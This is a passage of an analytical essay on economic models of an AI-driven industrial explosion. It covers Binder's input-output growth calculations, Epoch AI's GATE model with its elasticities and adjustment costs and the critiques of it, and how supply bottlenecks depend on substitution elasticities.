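Binder also tried robots at ten times the cost, with ten times as much computing per worker replaced. The growth rate at emergency use fell from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rose from 0.9 to 1.5 years. At present hours, the economy took 2.1 years to double. The two-fifths fall in the growth rate seems significant, though Binder wrote in his August essay that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect the rate significantly.

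At the central estimate, a firm that spends 30% of its revenue on wages would need at most 4.5 cents of robots and data centres per dollar of yearly sales. If they cost ten times as much, it would need up to 45 cents, which is no longer small. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude, so the computing estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Binder, replying to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could be a strong drag on growth, though he expected these costs to fall quickly.

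The fastest-growing economy would look very different from today's:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six industries make up about 10% of output now and would make up about 62%. Machinery's share would rise sixteenfold because machine makers would be supplying every industry's expansion, including their own. Unlike the growth rate, the shares depend on prices. Binder uses today's prices, which would change a great deal as the economy shifted, and he advises against taking the shares too literally.

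Binder also checked whether the result is peculiar to the United States, using coarser tables for 18 mostly rich OECD countries and assuming free labour and present working hours. He set aside Ireland, where multinationals shift profits and so inflate measured output, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look unreliable. Growth rates in the remaining countries ranged from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, which correspond to doubling times of 1.8 years and one year. The average was 0.54, the same as the US figure from these tables. He found no reliable data for China, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its economy uses more labour.

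The comparison makes it less likely that the result comes from a peculiarity of the US data. But the rates differ widely between countries, with Germany's about two-fifths below France's. Some of this variation could come from how each country's statisticians value capital, as the excluded British figure of 0.92 suggests. All 18 calculations assume that labour is free and that industries keep their present methods.

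### Saving and consumption

All the rates down to 0.59 assume that owners reinvest everything. To allow for consumption, Binder uses the Ramsey model, in which a single planner divides output between consumption now and growth that allows more consumption later. The planner's preferred growth rate is

(g − ρ) / η

where ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Binder reports estimates of η ranging from about 1 to 2, and cites a survey of more than 200 economists whose average answer was 1.35. Setting ρ to 0.1 and η to 1.5 reproduces his figures to within rounding, including the 0.32 at emergency use. The result is sensitive to η. With the same ρ, a value of 1 would give a growth rate of 0.49 and a doubling time of 1.4 years, while a value of 2 would give 0.245 and 2.8 years.

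A growth rate of 0.32 still requires people to save much more than they do now, reinvesting a little over half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital. If owners reinvested only a fifth, the growth rate would be roughly 0.12, and the economy would take about six years to double.

In his August essay, Binder wrote that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That is a growth rate of 0.42 a year, half of 0.83. The 0.83 figure is close to his results for emergency use before he adds mining costs and delays. Half of 0.59 would give a doubling time of about 28 months.

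Binder doubts that a single planner is a good guide to a world of competing countries and firms. If two countries start equal and can each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will be more than twice as large after two years. He thinks this competition would raise saving, but notes that people who feared war or some other catastrophe might prefer to consume now.

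One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked why growth would outrun what people want to buy, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Others replied that governments and companies could keep buying machines to compete, as in an arms race. The reader accepted that this was possible but thought it was a special case, different from ordinary economic growth. The maximum growth rate can't settle this, because it measures what industry could produce if its owners wanted more industry.

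### Assumptions about suppliers

Binder's calculation includes every purchase an industry makes, directly or through any chain of suppliers, and the capital behind each purchase. Its treatment of suppliers depends on several simplifications.

One assumption is that each industry keeps its 2017 proportions of inputs and capital at any size. Binder considers this cautious because firms would switch to methods that suit robots. For example, the lunches a mining company buys for its workers count as an input to ore, but a mine run by robots would not need them. Fixed proportions also rule out savings from producing at larger scale. But they can make growth look too fast, because a mine that has used up its best ore needs more capital for each ton.

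The model also simplifies by assuming full automation. Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, workers could move to it from the other tasks, so production could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers mattered. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that growth would take about five years, and he expects that AI would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. The argument assumes that people who leave other jobs can learn the remaining one.

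The maximum growth rate also describes a steady state, in which every industry already has the capacity it needs and all grow at the same rate, so no supplier can be a bottleneck by growing more slowly than its customers. A supplier that needs a lot of capital instead slows the whole economy by taking a larger share of new machines. In the two-good economy, doubling the capital that materials makers need raises their share of all capital from 40% to 57% and lowers the economy's growth rate from 0.6 to 0.43.

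This explains Binder's answer to the reader who thought chip production would hold back the rest of industry. In his reply to comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he set aside growth from today's factories, which he covers in the second part of the series. He did not see how chips could be the bottleneck in an economy already arranged for growth, because they were too small a share of the capital required, even assuming high costs, and more chip plants could make up for long lead times.

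The reader replied that this depended on whether much more spending could rapidly expand such a complex industry, and that chips might become the bottleneck only after several doublings. Binder's equation can't test that, because it assumes that an industry with twice the capital and twice the inputs always makes twice as much.

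## One production function for the whole economy: Epoch's GATE model

GATE treats the whole economy as one industry, whereas Binder's calculation separates 400. Its single kind of output can become anything, including food, a house, a machine tool or a rack of AI chips. Epoch AI built the model around a feedback loop. Spending on chips and research adds computing power, which lets AI take over more of the tasks people do. The extra labour raises output, and the economy invests some of that output in more chips and research.

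The simulation starts in 2025 and usually covers 80 years in yearly steps. Each year an imaginary planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize the value of consumption over the long run. Binder used the same approach, the Ramsey model, to allow for consumption.

### Labour, capital and land

World output in GATE is

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ

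A is the level of technology, which stays constant. K is ordinary capital, meaning everything durable except computing hardware. F is inputs whose supply is fixed, such as land or natural resources. T is the total labour done by people and AI systems. The exponents determine how strongly output responds to each input. With α at its default of 0.35, doubling capital alone raises output by 27%. The three exponents add up to one, so doubling T, K and F together doubles output.

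T combines the labour spent on a whole spectrum of tasks:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

The formula raises the labour on each task to the power ρ, averages the results over all tasks, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. Here ρ measures how easily one task replaces another, and is unrelated to the discount rate ρ in Binder's Ramsey formula. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − ρ). Epoch AI requires ρ to be negative, which keeps the elasticity below 1 and makes the tasks complements.

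People do the tasks that AI cannot yet do. On the other tasks, AI workers add to human ones. The number of AI workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. By default, that amount ranges from 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. Binder's eight-chip server performs about 10²⁴ operations a year, and he counts it as 130 workers, so GATE's AI labour starts out much more expensive than his on the hardest tasks. But in GATE, research can improve software up to 10,000-fold and computing per dollar of hardware up to 100,000-fold.

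These equations have no terms for steel, magnets or electricity. Y is final output, after subtracting the goods and services firms use up in production, so the equations leave out intermediate inputs and the firms that sell them. The only complementarity is between labour tasks. GATE could represent a magnet shortage only as a shortage of people to make magnets, and that shortage would end once AI could do their jobs, even if the magnet maker also lacked presses or ore.

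Epoch AI's documentation gives the default value of ρ as −0.65, which means an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.61. This value comes from a 2019 survey of estimates by Knoblach and colleagues, who put the long-run elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Converting both ends to values of ρ and averaging them gives −0.69, which Epoch AI treats as roughly −0.65. But Knoblach and colleagues measured how easily capital replaces labour, not how easily one task replaces another. GATE separately assumes an elasticity of exactly 1 between capital and labour, which is outside their range.

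The default for α comes from estimates of capital's share of income, which are generally around 0.35. The default for μ is zero, which removes the fixed factor because any number raised to the power zero is one. Unless a user changes that setting, shortages of land or ore can't limit output in GATE.

### What the remaining human tasks allow

When ρ is −1, T is the harmonic mean of the labour on each task, which is one divided by the average of 1/labour across tasks. If every task starts with one unit of human labour, T is 1.

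Now suppose AI does 90% of the tasks in unlimited amounts. One divided by an enormous number is practically zero, so only the other 10% of tasks add to the average. If the displaced workers cannot switch tasks, each remaining task still has one unit of labour, so the average is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and T is 10. If everyone moves to the remaining tasks, each has ten units of labour, so the average is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and T is 100.

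More generally, when AI does an unlimited amount of work on a share f of the tasks, T rises to (1 − f)^(1/ρ) times its original level if workers stay in their original tasks, and to (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1) times if they move to the remaining tasks.

| ρ | Elasticity | Half of tasks automated: workers stay / move | 90% automated: workers stay / move |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 / 64 | 100,000 / 1,000,000 |
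| −0.65 (default) | 0.61 | 2.9 / 5.8 | 35 / 350 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 / 4 | 10 / 100 |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.1 / 2.3 | 1.6 / 16 |
| Fixed proportions | 0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 10 |

GATE users can set ρ anywhere between −5 and −0.2, so the limit at 90% automation can vary by a factor of more than 60,000. Workers' ability to move matters most when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. With fixed proportions, automating 90% of tasks can raise output tenfold if workers can move to the remaining tasks, but not at all if they can't. Binder's argument that production could grow twentyfold if one task in 20 still needed people corresponds to fixed proportions and mobile workers, with 95% of tasks automated.

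GATE includes only the two extremes of how easily workers can switch tasks. By default, workers move freely between tasks, which Epoch AI says may overstate the speed of growth. An optional setting ties each worker to one task for life, which Epoch AI calls extremely conservative.

Output rises less than T because it also depends on capital, K. If K stays the same, a hundredfold increase in T raises output about 20-fold (100^0.65). The documentation's example gives a 2.25-fold rise in "total output" when ρ is −0.5 and a third of tasks receive infinite labour, but that figure is the rise in T. With capital unchanged, output would grow about 1.7-fold.

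The formula also shows why growth in GATE picks up long before full automation. Suppose AI takes over a tenth of the remaining human tasks in one year, raising its share of all tasks from 10% to 19%, and there is enough computing power to do them without limit. At the default ρ, with mobile workers, T rises by 31%. If ordinary capital also grows by 10%, output rises by 23%. With ρ at −5 and the same growth in capital, output rises by 12%, or by only 5% if workers also can't move between tasks.

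### When AI can do every task

Until the last task is automated, human labour limits T. Afterwards the planner can increase T by buying more computing power, just as it can increase K by buying more machines. If μ is zero, multiplying both by ten multiplies output by ten, and growth never has to slow for lack of an input.

A positive μ makes output grow more slowly than labour and capital. If μ is 0.05, the exponents on T and K add up to 0.95, so a thousandfold increase in both multiplies output by 1,000^0.95, or about 710. Each unit of labour and capital then produces 29% less than at the start. If μ is 0.3, the highest value Epoch AI allows, the same increase raises output only 126-fold.

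Even so, scarce land never stops growth in this formula. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), an episode of their podcast, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggested making F a complement to everything else, so that scarce resources would become more of a constraint as other inputs grew. If F starts with the same 5% share but has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with the other inputs, increasing those inputs tenfold raises output 6.9-fold. Increasing them a hundredfold raises it 17-fold, compared with 79-fold in GATE's formula. Output cannot exceed 20 times its original level, however much labour and capital the economy adds. With a doubling time of one year, GATE's assumption about F would start to matter a great deal within a few years.

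Before GATE, the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) treated machines as labour that an economy can accumulate, using a simple growth model of the whole economy. Machines complement human labour by getting better at the jobs they already do, and replace it by taking over new ones. At first the complementary effect is stronger and wages rise. Eventually replacement can outweigh it, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices while economic growth speeds up by a factor of ten or more. Hanson found much the same when he automated jobs one at a time and when he separated hardware and software from other capital. Like GATE, his model has no suppliers that could fall behind.

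### Adjustment costs in place of suppliers

GATE's substitute for supply-chain trouble is an adjustment cost, an extra charge for expanding capital quickly. To add an amount I of ordinary capital in a year, the planner has to spend

I + aI² / (2K)

The second term is the adjustment cost. It depends on I relative to the stock K, so adding the same factory quickly costs more in a small economy than in a large one. The parameter a is measured in years and defaults to 1. At that value, expanding the stock by 10% in a year adds 5% to the cost of the investment, and expanding it by 100% adds 50%.

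Computing hardware has a steeper charge. If x is the amount of hardware added in a year as a share of the existing stock, and V is what that stock would cost to buy today, the planner spends

V · [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χa)

With χ set to 2, this is the same formula as for ordinary capital. Epoch AI sets χ to 4 and a to 2 years for computing hardware, because chips depend on specialised equipment, materials and plants that are hard to expand.

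| Capital added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per dollar of ordinary capital | Cost per dollar of computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.05 | $1.34 |
| 30% | $1.15 | $2.31 |
| 50% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100% | $1.50 | $10.00 |

Both charges apply to replacements as well as additions. Hardware in GATE wears out at 30% a year, and the replacements needed just to keep the stock constant cost more than twice their list price.

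For ordinary capital, Epoch AI cites Groth's estimate that a was about 1 to 3 in Britain between 1970 and 2000, and another by Groth and Khan that ranged from 0.1 to 10. These estimates come from economies growing at normal rates, and the quadratic formula extends them to an economy adding capital several times faster, where nobody has measured the cost.

For chips, Epoch AI uses a study of 635 chip plants built between 1990 and 2020, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. These times support the two-year timescale, but the exponent of 4 is a judgement that chips must be harder to expand than other capital. Depending on the values chosen for the timescale and exponent within the range Epoch AI allows, doubling the stock of hardware in a year could cost from $2.33 to $156 per dollar of hardware.

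The documentation also overstates the adjustment costs on ordinary capital. It states that when *a* is one year, an economy that invests 100% of its capital stock in a year loses about 70% of the money to these costs. By the documentation's own formula, the loss is 27%, and the other 73% becomes new capital. The paper contains the same error.

An adjustment cost differs from a bottleneck in three ways. The planner can always pay more and receive the capital in the same year, whereas extra spending can only partly shorten the time it takes to build a real plant. The cost depends on the overall pace of investment and not on the type of capital, so a shortage of one type can't raise it. The cost per machine also stays the same as long as the growth rate does, so an economy whose capital grows at 60% a year pays about a third extra for every machine, however large it becomes.

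The charge does not apply to software. Better algorithms increase the output of every chip already installed, and in the model's default settings algorithms initially improve at 70% a year. GATE's supply of AI labour can therefore grow quickly even when new chips are very expensive.

### How fast ordinary capital can grow

GATE starts with $450 trillion of ordinary capital and annual output of $110 trillion, so each dollar of capital produces about 24 cents of output a year. Forethought's figures for US manufacturing give 48 cents, but GATE's capital includes homes, offices and roads that factories do not need.

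If the planner spent all of the first year's output on ordinary capital, it could add 22% to the stock after adjustment costs. Subtracting 6.5% for wear leaves a growth rate of 0.155 and a doubling time of 4.5 years, much longer than Binder's 1.2 years.

The starting capital stock may be too large, however. Epoch AI estimates it by dividing world saving, about $27 trillion a year, by a depreciation rate of 6%, which is correct if the stock isn't growing. With the world economy growing at 3% a year, the divisor would be 9%, giving a stock of $300 trillion, and a dollar of capital would produce 37 cents of output a year.

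Growth speeds up in GATE because extra labour makes each machine more productive. The Cobb–Douglas form has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between T and K, so ten times the labour with the same capital produces 4.5 times the output, and output has no ceiling as labour increases. To match Binder's growth rate of 0.59, each dollar of capital would have to produce 87 cents a year, which would cover wear, growth and adjustment costs but leave nothing for consumption or chips. That would take about seven times as much labour per unit of capital as today.

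Binder's economy cannot speed up in a comparable way, because his plants use inputs in fixed proportions and extra labour helps only by keeping them open longer. GATE's version is more plausible over decades, since firms with cheap labour would choose different equipment. But a steel mill that already runs day and night would not make many times more steel if it had seven times as many workers, human or robotic.

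GATE's AI labour also needs no robots, but this probably matters little because robots are such a small share of capital in Binder's central case. More importantly, GATE leaves out the machines, mines and power stations that seven times the labour would have to work with.

### The default path and what moves it

At default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who helped to develop the model, consider this extremely unlikely. Their main lesson was how easily growth accelerates. Growth above 30% a year required AI to automate about 50–70% of tasks.

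On the default path, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, because workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year and full automation would let AI do most of their work. Potlogea and Ho discuss several reasons why real investors spend far less, including doubts about automation and the limited share of the benefits that AI companies capture. They are not sure which reason matters most, and they accept that the model might be wrong in ways that investors can see.

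Epoch AI added three options to make the results less extreme. One makes research less rewarding, because AI companies don't capture all of its benefits. Another makes investors uncertain about how much AI can ever automate, and the third keeps workers from changing tasks. Potlogea and Ho switched on all three, dividing the effect of research spending by ten and assuming investors saw a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. World output still grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year around full automation. With only the research and uncertainty options on, AI investment in the first year fell from 24% of output to about 15%.

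This test covers the planner's incentives and the movement of workers. None of the options makes steel, power or machinery harder to supply, so the results cannot show how growth would respond to a slow supplier. Potlogea and Ho also report that much stronger complementarity between tasks usually does not prevent an acceleration. This agrees with the task formula, where a low elasticity slows growth but automating more tasks still raises the limit as long as workers can move.

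According to the documentation, the most important settings are the computing power needed to automate every task, the range of computing power over which automation happens, and the returns to research on hardware and software. These mostly determine when AI arrives and how cheap it is. Epoch AI has promised a proper sensitivity analysis, but the documentation contains only this summary and a remark that results are generally similar if some tasks can never be automated, provided that AI can do enough of the others. It doesn't show how growth changes with α, μ or the adjustment costs.

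Benzell and Fradkin tried different settings in the public version of the model. When Fradkin narrowed the range of computing power over which automation happens, from 55% of the distance to full automation to 40%, the large rise in GDP moved from 2027 to 2028. With the most pessimistic settings available, Benzell still got 10% growth in 2030. Both put the chance of the default 2027 figure at around one in a thousand. They thought a useful planning tool should also be able to show a future with no sudden acceleration, which GATE's permitted settings did not seem to allow.

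Benzell's experiment weakens the argument that GATE's conclusions are robust. If every permitted combination of settings produces rapid growth, the result comes largely from the model's structure, and the test reveals little about the alternatives that the structure excludes. Potlogea and Ho make the related point that the more bottlenecks a modeller adds to get believable growth, the more the modeller has chosen the answer in advance.

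### Limits that the modellers accept

Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not its own view of the future. It also warns that the model is likely to make poor predictions close to full automation and afterwards. In its example, spending on training AI falls to zero in the model once AI can do everything people do, although better AI might still be valuable. This matters for comparisons with Forethought and Binder, who both start from full automation. GATE is better suited to the years before that point, when their calculations don't yet apply.

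Some omissions make GATE's growth too slow. Technology outside AI never improves in the model, so AI systems can't invent a better furnace or a cheaper battery. Epoch AI left out such improvements partly because they would often make growth accelerate without limit, which its method cannot handle. It expects that a version with them would also need constraints from energy, waste heat and scarce raw materials. The current model has one such physical limit, a cap on the computing the world can do each year, based on the assumption that computers can use at most 1% of the energy that the Earth gives off as heat.

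Other omissions make growth too fast. Epoch AI lists AI training data, regulations that reserve jobs for people, and complementarities between labour, capital and scarce resources. It also lists complementarity between goods that are easy to automate and those that are hard to automate, which would come closest to representing a supply chain. Epoch AI suggests that future versions may add some of these, and expects these additions to make bottlenecks more severe. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI also said that the model still needed to be calibrated to real-world data.

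The single planner removes another kind of friction because it knows the whole future path of automation, unless a user switches on uncertainty, and never duplicates a rival's chip plant. GATE has no prices, wages or interest rates, so a shortage cannot make anything more expensive, and users cannot check the model's predictions against markets. In a real economy, firms would learn from rising prices which suppliers to expand. GATE doesn't need prices for this because it has only one stock of ordinary capital, and any dollar of it suits any purpose.

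### Objections to a single elasticity

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI and called GATE an impressive achievement, particularly in its treatment of hardware and software. His main concern was the fixed value of ρ. He argued that the relationship between people and AI will change as AI improves. An AI system that does routine work makes experienced professionals more valuable, but a better one might supervise or replace them. He therefore thought many of GATE's qualitative predictions could change if ρ varied over time or differed greatly between parts of the economy.

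In the task formula, differences between parts of the economy could matter a great deal. At the default ρ, automating 99% of tasks without limit raises T about 1,200-fold, even if no worker changes tasks. If the last 1% of tasks were needed in fixed proportion to all the others, T would not rise at all until people moved into them. An average ρ estimated for the whole economy would give little indication of whether such tasks exist.

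Benzell and Fradkin also objected to this assumption, for a different reason. A single ρ implies that trimming a hedge can replace driving a bus as easily as any other task can. Benzell did not know how anyone would start to estimate ρ. He pointed out that the framework GATE borrows, by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, allows a separate elasticity in each industry. Fradkin added that AI could automate every step of one production process long before it can do every task in the economy, and that productivity might jump once that process is fully automated. Since a uniform ρ averages over such processes, it could make growth look too slow in some industries and too fast in others. GATE also has no parameter for how easily one product replaces another.

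Golub also questioned the idea that digital workers accumulate. An AI worker is a copy of a program that a company can start and stop at will, so he thought that software and specialised physical capital accumulate instead. The two descriptions are nearly interchangeable in GATE, because computing power converts into workers at a known rate. The distinction matters more for supply chains, because a larger stock of chips requires more chip plants, lithography machines and power stations. GATE reduces all of these to the parameters of one adjustment cost. Golub asked Epoch AI to explain its assumptions about these costs, especially the formula for ordinary capital, which the paper presents as standard in the economic literature.

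## How easily one input can replace another

GATE uses one elasticity of substitution between tasks, but whether a slow supplier holds back its customers depends on the elasticity between inputs such as steel, electricity, magnets and machines. If that elasticity is 0.5, when one input's relative price rises 1%, buyers use 0.5% less of it relative to the others.

Most economic models represent this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

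Y = [s₁x₁^r + s₂x₂^r + …]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and Y is output as a multiple of its starting level. Each x is the amount of an input as a multiple of its starting amount, and each s is that input's starting share of costs. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the Cobb–Douglas form, x₁^s₁ · x₂^s₂ …. As σ approaches 0, Y approaches the smallest of the x's.

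Suppose one input accounts for 1% of costs, and its supply stays the same while every other input grows tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and

Y = 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 1 / 0.109 = 9.2

| Elasticity | Output when other inputs grow 10-fold | Output when other inputs grow 1,000-fold | Fixed input's share of costs after 10-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 933 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 91 | 9% |
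| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 99% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If one input that initially makes up 1% of costs stays fixed while all the others grow tenfold, output is nearly the same whether the elasticity of substitution is 1 or 0.5. If the others grow a thousandfold, which takes ten years at one doubling a year, output is about ten times higher with an elasticity of 1 than with 0.5. However much the other inputs grow, output can't exceed 100 times its starting level with an elasticity of 0.5, or about 3.2 times with an elasticity of 0.2.

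An input whose supply grows slowly has a similar effect, but later. Suppose the 1% input doubles every four years and all the others double every year. Output grows at the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their current cost shares. With an elasticity of 0.2, the slow input's share reaches half after 2.2 years, and by then output growth has fallen from 0.69 to 0.43 a year. Reaching half takes 8.8 years with an elasticity of 0.5 and 35 years with 0.8. These times assume the other inputs keep doubling every year, although slower output growth would soon slow them as well.

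### Fixed proportions and steady growth

Binder's main calculation uses fixed proportions, so its elasticity of substitution is zero. GATE uses an elasticity of 1 between capital, labour and its fixed factor, and about 0.61 between tasks. Forethought's ratio of output to capital does not involve an elasticity.

Binder's economy doubles in 1.2 years even though he assumes fixed proportions between inputs, which sounds like the most pessimistic assumption. In the CES formula, if every input grows by the same factor, output also grows by that factor, whatever the elasticity. A carmaker with twice the motors, magnets, steel and machines can make twice as many cars, whether or not motors could have replaced magnets. Fixed proportions therefore slow growth only when some supplier falls behind, which cannot happen in Binder's steady state.

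They may even make his growth rate too low, because they prevent firms from changing methods when costs change. In the two-industry economy described earlier, materials makers own $1.50 of machines and use up $0.10 of materials for each dollar of output, and the economy grows at 0.6 a year. Suppose an older method needs only $1.00 of machines but uses up $0.20 of materials. Materials makers must then produce $50 of output instead of $44.44 to supply the $40 of materials needed for $100 of machines. The total capital needed to make those machines falls from $166.67 to $150, and the growth rate rises to 0.67. Firms may have abandoned the older method because it took more workers, which would hardly matter in an economy with cheap robots.

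### Changing methods when labour becomes cheap

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder tested how much his assumption of fixed production methods mattered. Today's firms chose their methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low, so they use a lot of durable equipment and few workers. In his model, robots and computing do a person's work for about 8% of the current wage, and tying up capital becomes expensive because it could be used to produce more capital elsewhere.

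In one test, each industry could replace capital with labour according to the CES formula. With labour at 8% of its old price and the cost of machines unchanged, a firm with an elasticity of 0.5 would use about 3.5 times as much labour per machine. With an elasticity of 1 it would use 12.5 times as much, and with fixed proportions it would change nothing. But the cost of using a machine also depends on the growth rate, so Binder solved for prices, production methods and growth together. In the solution, half the industries more than halved their ordinary capital per unit of output, and half more than doubled the robots and computing they used.

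Binder warns against taking these results too seriously. Economists estimated the elasticities from small differences in wages, and he extended them to a collapse in the price of labour. He also had little evidence on how the elasticity varies between industries.

Binder combined this test with three other changes. The one he trusts most removes whatever firms buy only because they employ people, such as offices, payroll services and drivers' cabs. Another raises output per unit of input by roughly a tenth, because AI could manage every plant as well as the best ones are managed. This is far less than the factor of two to four that Forethought allows for AI direction. Binder counts half of this gain as saving labour, which adds little when labour is already cheap.

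The remaining change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If an economy doubles every year, its output grows more than a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasts that long would contribute almost nothing to total production for most of its life. Binder's higher figures rest on estimates by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, of how far engineers could simplify each type of equipment. He says no measurements support these estimates, although he expects the total to be more reliable than the individual estimates.

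| Methods available | Growth rate | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.68 | 12 |
| Today's, without purchases made for human workers | 0.88 | 9 |
| Also better management, shorter-lived equipment and more labour per machine | 1.28–1.41 | 6 |
| Today's and the most comparable older methods, without purchases made for human workers | 1.12 | 7 |
| Today's and all comparable older methods, with better management and shorter-lived equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 5 |

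All these rates assume emergency use, full reinvestment and the shorter construction and delivery times that Binder expects AI to achieve. They leave out the extra capital needed for poorer ore and for replacing fossil fuels, which lowered the growth rate in his first calculation. He didn't recalculate that adjustment for the new methods, but doubts that it would change the overall result. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means a doubling time of four to eight months.

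### Methods from 1947 to 2017

The last two rows of the table come from a different test, in which Binder looked at methods that American industry had actually used instead of estimating how easily labour could replace capital. He calculates that the economy's maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947, because manufacturers mostly saved labour by adding machines. An old steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment could therefore be a better choice for a robot economy than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery.

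Binder uses input-output tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, treating each year as an island with its own methods. The 2017 island supplies robots and computing to the others, which have no industries that make them. The islands can trade a good only if it has stayed similar enough over the decades. Aluminium qualifies, but he excludes business services because accountants in 1947 and 2017 did very different work. That leaves 97 of the 398 industries comparable with at least some earlier tables.

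For each of these goods, a computer search chose the mix of years that gave the fastest overall growth. An industry that uses a given year's method must take everything that came with it, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 also uses construction firms and lawyers from 1972. The search took heavy industrial goods mostly from the oldest tables and machinery mostly from 1987, and made little use of 1972. Binder also tried 1967, 1977 and 1997, but dropped them because the search gave them almost no weight.

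The effect of older methods is clearest in the fourth row. Adding them for the goods that Binder could compare most reliably, in units such as tons or kilowatt-hours, raises the growth rate from 0.88 to 1.12. The higher rates in the last row depend on weaker comparisons, some of them based on inflation-adjusted shipment values, and he is less confident that industry could achieve those rates. He left labour-for-capital substitution out of this test because the older methods already include it.

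The result is good evidence that present methods do not limit growth, since factories have used the alternatives at full scale. It is weaker evidence about how quickly an economy could adopt them. Much of the equipment in a 1947 steel mill is no longer made, so the first new mill of that kind would need its own suppliers. Older industries also could not make as wide a range of goods as today's, and goods that closely match in tons may still differ in quality.

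Neither test lets buyers replace a product whose supplier has fallen behind. In the CES test, each industry keeps its 2017 purchases of intermediate inputs, apart from the extra energy that robots use. In the historical test, an industry that switches from the 2017 method to the 1947 one swaps one fixed list of purchases for another. A shortage of magnets would therefore do as much damage as before to any industry whose chosen method requires them.

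### Small and large changes in supply

Hulten's theorem seems to show that a supplier's importance depends only on its size. Charles Hulten proved in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs* (1978) that, in an efficient competitive economy, a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by that gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. If an industry's sales equal 2% of GDP, a 10% gain in its productivity raises output by about 0.2%. The calculation needs no elasticities or information about who buys from whom, because firms have already adjusted their purchases to prices.

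The theorem has led to simple rules of thumb. For example, the pseudonymous writer parrotrobot says in *parrotrobot's Shortform* that if a sector is 11% of GDP, the economy is "11% bottlenecked" on it.

The theorem also underlies one of the best-known low forecasts for AI, by the economist Daron Acemoglu. As *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises it, AI can affect 20% of US tasks, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With labour savings averaging 27% on each automated task, Acemoglu estimated that productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. This result implies total cost savings of about 15% per automated task, since wages are only part of the cost. This is a reasonable use of the theorem because the change is small. The theorem would be a poor guide to an economy in which most industries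 grow a thousandfold and a few do not.

Large changes shift the sales shares. Applying the theorem's weights unchanged to the earlier example, in which 99% of inputs grow tenfold, gives a 9.8-fold increase in output, the same as with an elasticity of 1. The shares stay constant only at that elasticity. At 0.5, the share of the input that didn't grow rises from 1% to 9%, and at 0.2 it rises to 99%.

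Baqaee and Farhi extended the correction to Hulten's theorem to a whole network of industries in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019). To a second approximation, the effect of a shock to an industry is the size of the shock times the average of the industry's sales share before and after it. They applied this to the oil shocks of the 1970s, when supply fell about 13% short of its trend. Oil was 1.8% of world output beforehand, so Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 0.13 × 1.8%, or 0.23%. But oil's share rose to 7.6%, and using the average of 4.7% gives a loss of 0.61%, nearly three times as large.

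When inputs are complements, the same correction makes losses larger and gains smaller. This affects gradual growth as well as sudden shortages, because industries whose productivity lags take up a growing share of spending. Baqaee and Farhi estimated that this process reduced US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by a cumulative 20 percentage points. In an industrial explosion, the gap between fast and slow industries could become as large in a few years as it did over several decades of ordinary growth.

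The correction is also an approximation, and for a much larger shortage the average of the two shares would be inaccurate. The full CES formula is exact only if the elasticity stays constant. Economists have not measured the elasticity in an economy where one input is a thousand times scarcer relative to the others than it is today.

### Measured elasticities

Most estimates of the short-run elasticity of substitution between intermediate inputs are close to zero, which means industries can hardly replace one input with another. Enghin Atalay's *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (2017) estimates this elasticity from annual data on the prices and quantities of inputs that US industries bought between 1997 and 2013. It finds an elasticity near zero between goods from different industries, and a higher one, roughly 0.4 to 0.8, between intermediate inputs as a whole and an industry's own capital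 and labour. These estimates reflect how buyers respond over about a year.

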